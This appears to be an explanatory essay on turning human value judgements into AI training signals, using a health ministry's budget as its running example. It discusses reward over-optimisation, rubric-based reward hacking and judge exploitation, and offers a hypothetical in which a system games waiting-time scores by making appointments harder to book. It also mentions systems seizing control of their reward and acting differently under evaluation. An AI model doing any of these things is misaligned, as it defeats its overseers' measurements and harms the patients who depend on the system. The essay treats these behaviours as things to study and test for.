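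Fitting a reward model also assumes that a single number can represent how good each option is. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people sometimes can't rank two options. They think the method suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Running a general-purpose assistant is not such a task, but dividing a fixed budget is, because the ministry has to make the trade-off whether or not anyone wants to.

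### Points for each criterion

HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, shows how large a rubric project can get. It covers 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes a successor from April 2026 that uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots, with every example reviewed by at least three physicians.

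So experts can make as many small judgements as Irving and Askell had in mind, or at least come close. But these judgements concern what makes a good medical answer, and none involves weighing one patient's health against another's. Averages over so many criteria can also hide serious failures. The survey reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies.

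The usual way of adding up the points makes this worse. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the points available, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can therefore make up for missing a critical one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. Telling them to call an ambulance is worth 10 points, and five pieces of general advice are worth 4 points each. An answer that gives all the general advice but never mentions an ambulance scores 67%, and one that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 33%. The developers could make the ambulance criterion worth more than 20 points, so that it outweighs all the general advice, or they could group the criteria so that the general advice earns nothing unless the answer also says to call an ambulance.

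Yes-or-no criteria also ignore differences in amount. Suppose the ministry gives 3 points to any budget that relieves at least 10,000 years of severe hip pain. A budget that relieves 9,900 years gets no points, and one that relieves 20,000 gets the same 3 points as one that relieves 10,000. Past the threshold, further relief has zero weight, as if the ministry had left pain out. The ministry should therefore keep its formula for amounts and use a rubric for yes-or-no matters, such as whether a plan complies with disability law.

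### What a written statement leaves open

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

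OpenAI's Model Spec settles some conflicts by setting firm safety boundaries and a chain of command that determines whose instructions a model should follow when they clash (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). But it doesn't say how to trade off its five values against each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that these values frequently conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

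Answers to small value questions could fill that gap. If a year of severe hip pain is as bad as losing between 0.13 and 0.30 years of healthy life, saving a child with 80 years ahead is worth as much as freeing between 267 and 615 people from that pain for a year. The ministry's statement could therefore include three examples: the system should choose saving the child over relieving 200 people, choose relieving 700 people over saving the child, and ask when the number is 400.

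Anthropic's constitution leaves even more to the model, since it relies more on cultivated judgement than on strict rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the rules of action in the Model Spec, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. A system with good judgement might deal better with a case that neither document covers. The ministry would still have to test the system to find out what rate it was using.

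A statement of how models should behave can also describe behaviour they don't yet show. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

### Pushing a score too far

All three methods usually end by training a system to raise a score, which comes from a reward model, a rubric or a judge applying written principles. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this training goes on too long. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised against the smaller models. Beyond a certain point, the score from the large model fell. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites this result as the standard example of over-optimisation.

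In the simplest version of the experiment, a system writes many answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The large model's score roughly followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

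*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows how this can happen in an example with only three possible answers to a request. An answer's quality is the chance that it is acceptable. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that people's choices happened to favour, perhaps a confident tone.

| Answer | Share before training | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
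|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward looks good at first. If you draw two different answers from the untrained system, the better one gets the higher reward 92% of the time, because the system rarely gives answer C. Training then multiplies each answer's share by e^(strength × reward) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

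| Strength of training | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps a lot because it replaces B with A, but stronger training then replaces A with C, the worst of the three. The average reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would see no reason to stop training.

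Language models can give far more than three answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that when strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's data, the score can depend mostly on superficial features such as length or flattery.

### Which errors do harm

Some mistakes in a reward model don't matter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically which answers become more common during training, in a simplified setting with a single request. If the system's answers start with an average score of 50, it usually makes no difference whether a terrible answer gets 5 or 20, because training makes that answer less common either way. Wrong scores for answers that the system almost never gives also have little effect.

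The finding about rare answers holds only for a limited amount of training, so it does not contradict Gans's example, where an answer with a 2% share takes over. The longer the training, the rarer an answer has to be for the finding to hold. In the table, C does little damage at a strength of 10 but ruins the system at 500.

Some scoring errors even help training. The system can stall for a long time on a mediocre answer that it already gives often. If the ministry's system starts out proposing last year's passable budget nearly every time, scoring that budget lower than it deserves may get the system to better ones sooner. By the same logic, overrating a poor budget can slow training down even if that budget never gets the top score.

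Developers mostly judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers as people do, which counts every ranking error equally. When Shang and colleagues gave more weight to harmful errors, the resulting measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though sometimes still weakly. For the ministry, a k of 2 may therefore be harmless on one leaf but decide the budget on another, depending partly on what the system tends to propose before training.

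### What a better judge can't fix

Rubrics can also become less reliable when a model is trained to satisfy them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with another model judging whether its answers met each criterion. Three much stronger models marked the same answers, but their marks were not used in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and counted how many all three stronger models rejected.

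With a weaker judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the better judge was still improving at the end.

Both judges wrongly credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should prevent some of these mistakes, for much the same reason that people find leaf questions easier than root questions.

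Using the better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. Strong models marking with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those judging the answers as a whole preferred the ones from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because so many criteria rewarded an answer for including something, which encourages long answers with many claims.

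*RubricArmor* repairs faults in a rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. Dropping criteria makes it harder for the system to exploit the judge's quirks, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Do language models already know the answers?

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so asking people value questions may seem unnecessary. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested how much moral judgement they could draw out of four models trained only to predict text, without using any human answers. An algorithm gave a few moral claims random true-or-false labels, then added and revised labels until the model could predict each one well from the others and no labels contradicted each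 other.

The method worked very well on everyday moral questions. All four models reached at least 81% accuracy on a sample of 2,024 human judgements, and training on the models' labels worked about as well as training on human labels. The method did worst on questions that ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, which are the questions most like an exchange rate. Two of the smaller models got only 60% of these right and the largest got 82%, while guessing would get 50%.

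Today's leading models are much stronger than the four in the study, so they may do better at this. The test questions are a more lasting problem. The dataset with the pleasantness questions relies on English speakers recruited in three countries, and it excludes ambiguous items, keeping those on which most people agreed. High accuracy on such a test shows that a model knows the uncontroversial answers, but the ministry mostly needs answers to contested questions.

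In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked directly for exchange rates in language models. They had the models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a scale to the choices, much as Thurstone did with people. Some models' choices implied that a life in one country was worth several times as much as a life in another, which hardly anyone would defend. Critics objected that the rates shift with the wording of the question. If so, the models may have no settled rates, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to use them in place of a survey.

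The ministry could still save effort by using a model's predictions as first guesses for every leaf and collecting human answers only for a random sample and for the leaves that decide the budget. But a prediction has no authority of its own. The Model Spec applies this view to individual users in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, which says that models should help people think a choice through without treating a forecast of their final answer as the answer.

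### Knowing is not acting

A system can correctly answer questions about what people value and still act differently. Suppose the ministry's system earns points for reducing the hours that patients spend in waiting rooms. It could make appointments harder to book, so that fewer people come. If asked whether this is a good plan, it might use what it has learned about people to answer no and explain why. It could still follow the plan because its training rewarded reducing those hours.

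Some researchers think that a model's knowledge of human values removes much of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should aim for. If the model can reliably score any outcome, developers can train another system on that score without describing human values themselves. Others reply that the system being trained receives only a number from a computer or a button press from a person, and that a capable enough system may find it easier to control the number or the person than to earn the score honestly. The first group answers that people can keep control of the scoring, since judging a plan is easier than making one and other AI tools can help them. That may be right for hospital budgets, but the evidence from rubrics suggests that it depends heavily on how good the judge is.

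Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. In *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026), researchers pushed four language models towards or away from particular values, such as security or pleasure, and measured ten values before and after. Changes with about the same effect on the intended value sometimes differed considerably in how much the other values moved together. A ministry that trains its system to take pain more seriously should check that the system hasn't started to treat life with a disability as worth less.

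### Testing the trained system

A test procedure for the ministry could go as follows.

1. **Held-out judgements.** Before training, set aside some people's answers and some whole topics, and see how well the system predicts them. Judge the result against people's own consistency. If people repeat their answers only 75% of the time, even a perfect system could predict at most 85% of them, and only 75% if the inconsistency comes from half the people guessing.
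2. **Exchange rates.** Offer the system the same trade in varying amounts until its choice switches, and repeat this with different wording. If people's answers centre on 400 years of pain relief per child saved and the system switches at 800, k is 2.
3. **Root questions.** Have people compare whole budgets without seeing the system's ranking, and look at its worst disagreements with them as well as the average.
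4. **Other values.** Repeat questions on topics that the training didn't target, and compare the answers with those from before training.
5. **Behaviour.** Ask the system to judge a plan like the booking trick. Then give it a task in which that plan would earn points, and see what it does.
6. **A search for bad winners.** Have the system write 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 budgets, and show people the highest-scoring one from each batch, mixed in with ordinary budgets. If the score keeps rising while people's approval falls, the search has gone too far.

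The search for bad winners is the most important test, because it checks answers that the other tests don't. In Gans's example, a random sample of 20 answers would miss C about two-thirds of the time, but ranking the answers by reward would put C first. The ministry should search harder than the finished system will, for instance by telling a second system to find budgets that score well but people would hate. When the ministry finds one, it can trace the fault to a leaf, a missing attribute or the formula, as it would with a conflict between the formula and people's choices.

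People can't check everything, so other models will have to do some of the checking during training. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* marked the system's answers to unfamiliar questions twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from a different family of models. A growing gap between the two marks is an early warning. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the ministry still needs people for the final search.

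A behaviour test is informative only if the system would behave the same way in real use. The new Model Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like an evaluation. The ministry would still have to check that the system follows this instruction.

### Keeping the weights outside

The ministry may not need to train its exchange rates into the system. Gans compares two ways of building a predictor. Suppose a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Developers can build that ratio into the training, or they can train the predictor to give accurate probabilities and have doctors act whenever the probability of disease is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The two methods are equivalent if the predictor has finished learning. But weighting the errors during training also affects what the predictor learns, and it can blur the difference between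 a patient with a 5% risk and one with a 20% risk in a way that nobody can undo afterwards.

Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training a system to predict accurately and applying the weights afterwards is at least as good as applying them during training, for every possible set of values. The main condition is that weighting makes extra information less valuable to the learner, which doesn't always hold. This approach can also fail in practice, because people may not use probabilities well. Gans cites a study in which radiologists overrode confident, well-calibrated predictions with their own less accurate judgements.

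Under this approach, the ministry trains a system to predict deaths prevented, years of pain relieved and hours saved, and keeps the value judgements in the formula. Voters can then see the weights, and the ministry can change one without retraining the system. It can also run the formula many times with different weights, which it couldn't easily do if training had fixed a single set.

### Acting on a range

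The table uses the ministry's earlier figures for the next £1 million and varies one value judgement in each row. The priority for the worst off ranges from none to NICE's higher severity weight, and the highest value for an hour saved is inferred from American speed limits.

| Programme | Uncertain judgement | Range | Years of healthy life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Weight for the worst off | 1 to 1.7 | 100 to 170 |
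| Hip replacement | Loss from a year of severe pain | 0.13 to 0.30 years | 78 to 180 |
| Shorter waits | Value of an hour saved | 0.5 to 2.8 hours | 6 to 32 |

Shorter waits come last whatever the right weights are, so the system can put them last without asking anyone. Either vaccination or hip replacement could come first, depending on the weights, so the system should refer that choice to people and tell them what it depends on. With no priority for the worst off, hip replacement comes first if a year of pain is as bad as losing more than 0.17 years of healthy life. With the full severity weight, the threshold is 0.28 years.

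Tan and colleagues mention ranges of value as one alternative to a single number, since they can represent options that people can't rank. But comparing the ranges alone would send too many choices to people. Suppose one hospital relieves 600 years of pain per £1 million and another relieves 500. Their values run from 78 to 180 and from 65 to 150. These ranges overlap, but the first hospital is always better because the same weight on pain relief applies to both. The system therefore has to try different weights and recalculate both options with each one.

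Referring every close call would also wear people out, and they may then approve whatever the system lists first. The ministry could let the system decide when the most that anyone could lose is small, say 10 years of healthy life. It would have to apply that limit to the total across related decisions, or a large choice could avoid referral by being split into a hundred small ones. The system should also refer any plan that is very unlike the ones people have judged, even if it scores best at every weight, because no range reflects an attribute that was left out.

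### When waiting isn't safe

Asking people takes time, and patients go without treatment while it happens. Suppose the ministry has £10 million to spend each month and loses whatever it doesn't spend. If it waited a month for a panel to choose between surgery and vaccination, people would lose at least 1,000 years of healthy life, since each £1 million spent on vaccination adds at least 100 such years.

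A provisional split loses far fewer years. If the ministry spends all the money on surgery and vaccination is the better choice, it loses up to 92 years per million. If it spends everything on vaccination and surgery is better, it loses up to 80. Spending about 47% on surgery and 53% on vaccination limits the loss to 43 per million either way, or about 430 years for the month. So the system should start with the split while the panel meets, and adjust the spending when the panel reports.

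That works because the ministry can undo a month's spending pattern. Closing a surgical unit is harder to undo, because the surgeons will leave and may not come back. A wrong decision could do far more harm than a month's delay, so the system should wait even if the unit looks like poor value under most weights. If the ministry can carry unspent money over to the next month, waiting does less harm in every case.

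In a measles outbreak there may be no time to ask anyone, so the people responsible should decide beforehand what the system may do, how much it may spend and how soon it must report. They shouldn't assume that doing nothing is the safest default. In this example, leaving vaccines in storage while they discuss the exchange rate would be worse than any choice in the table.
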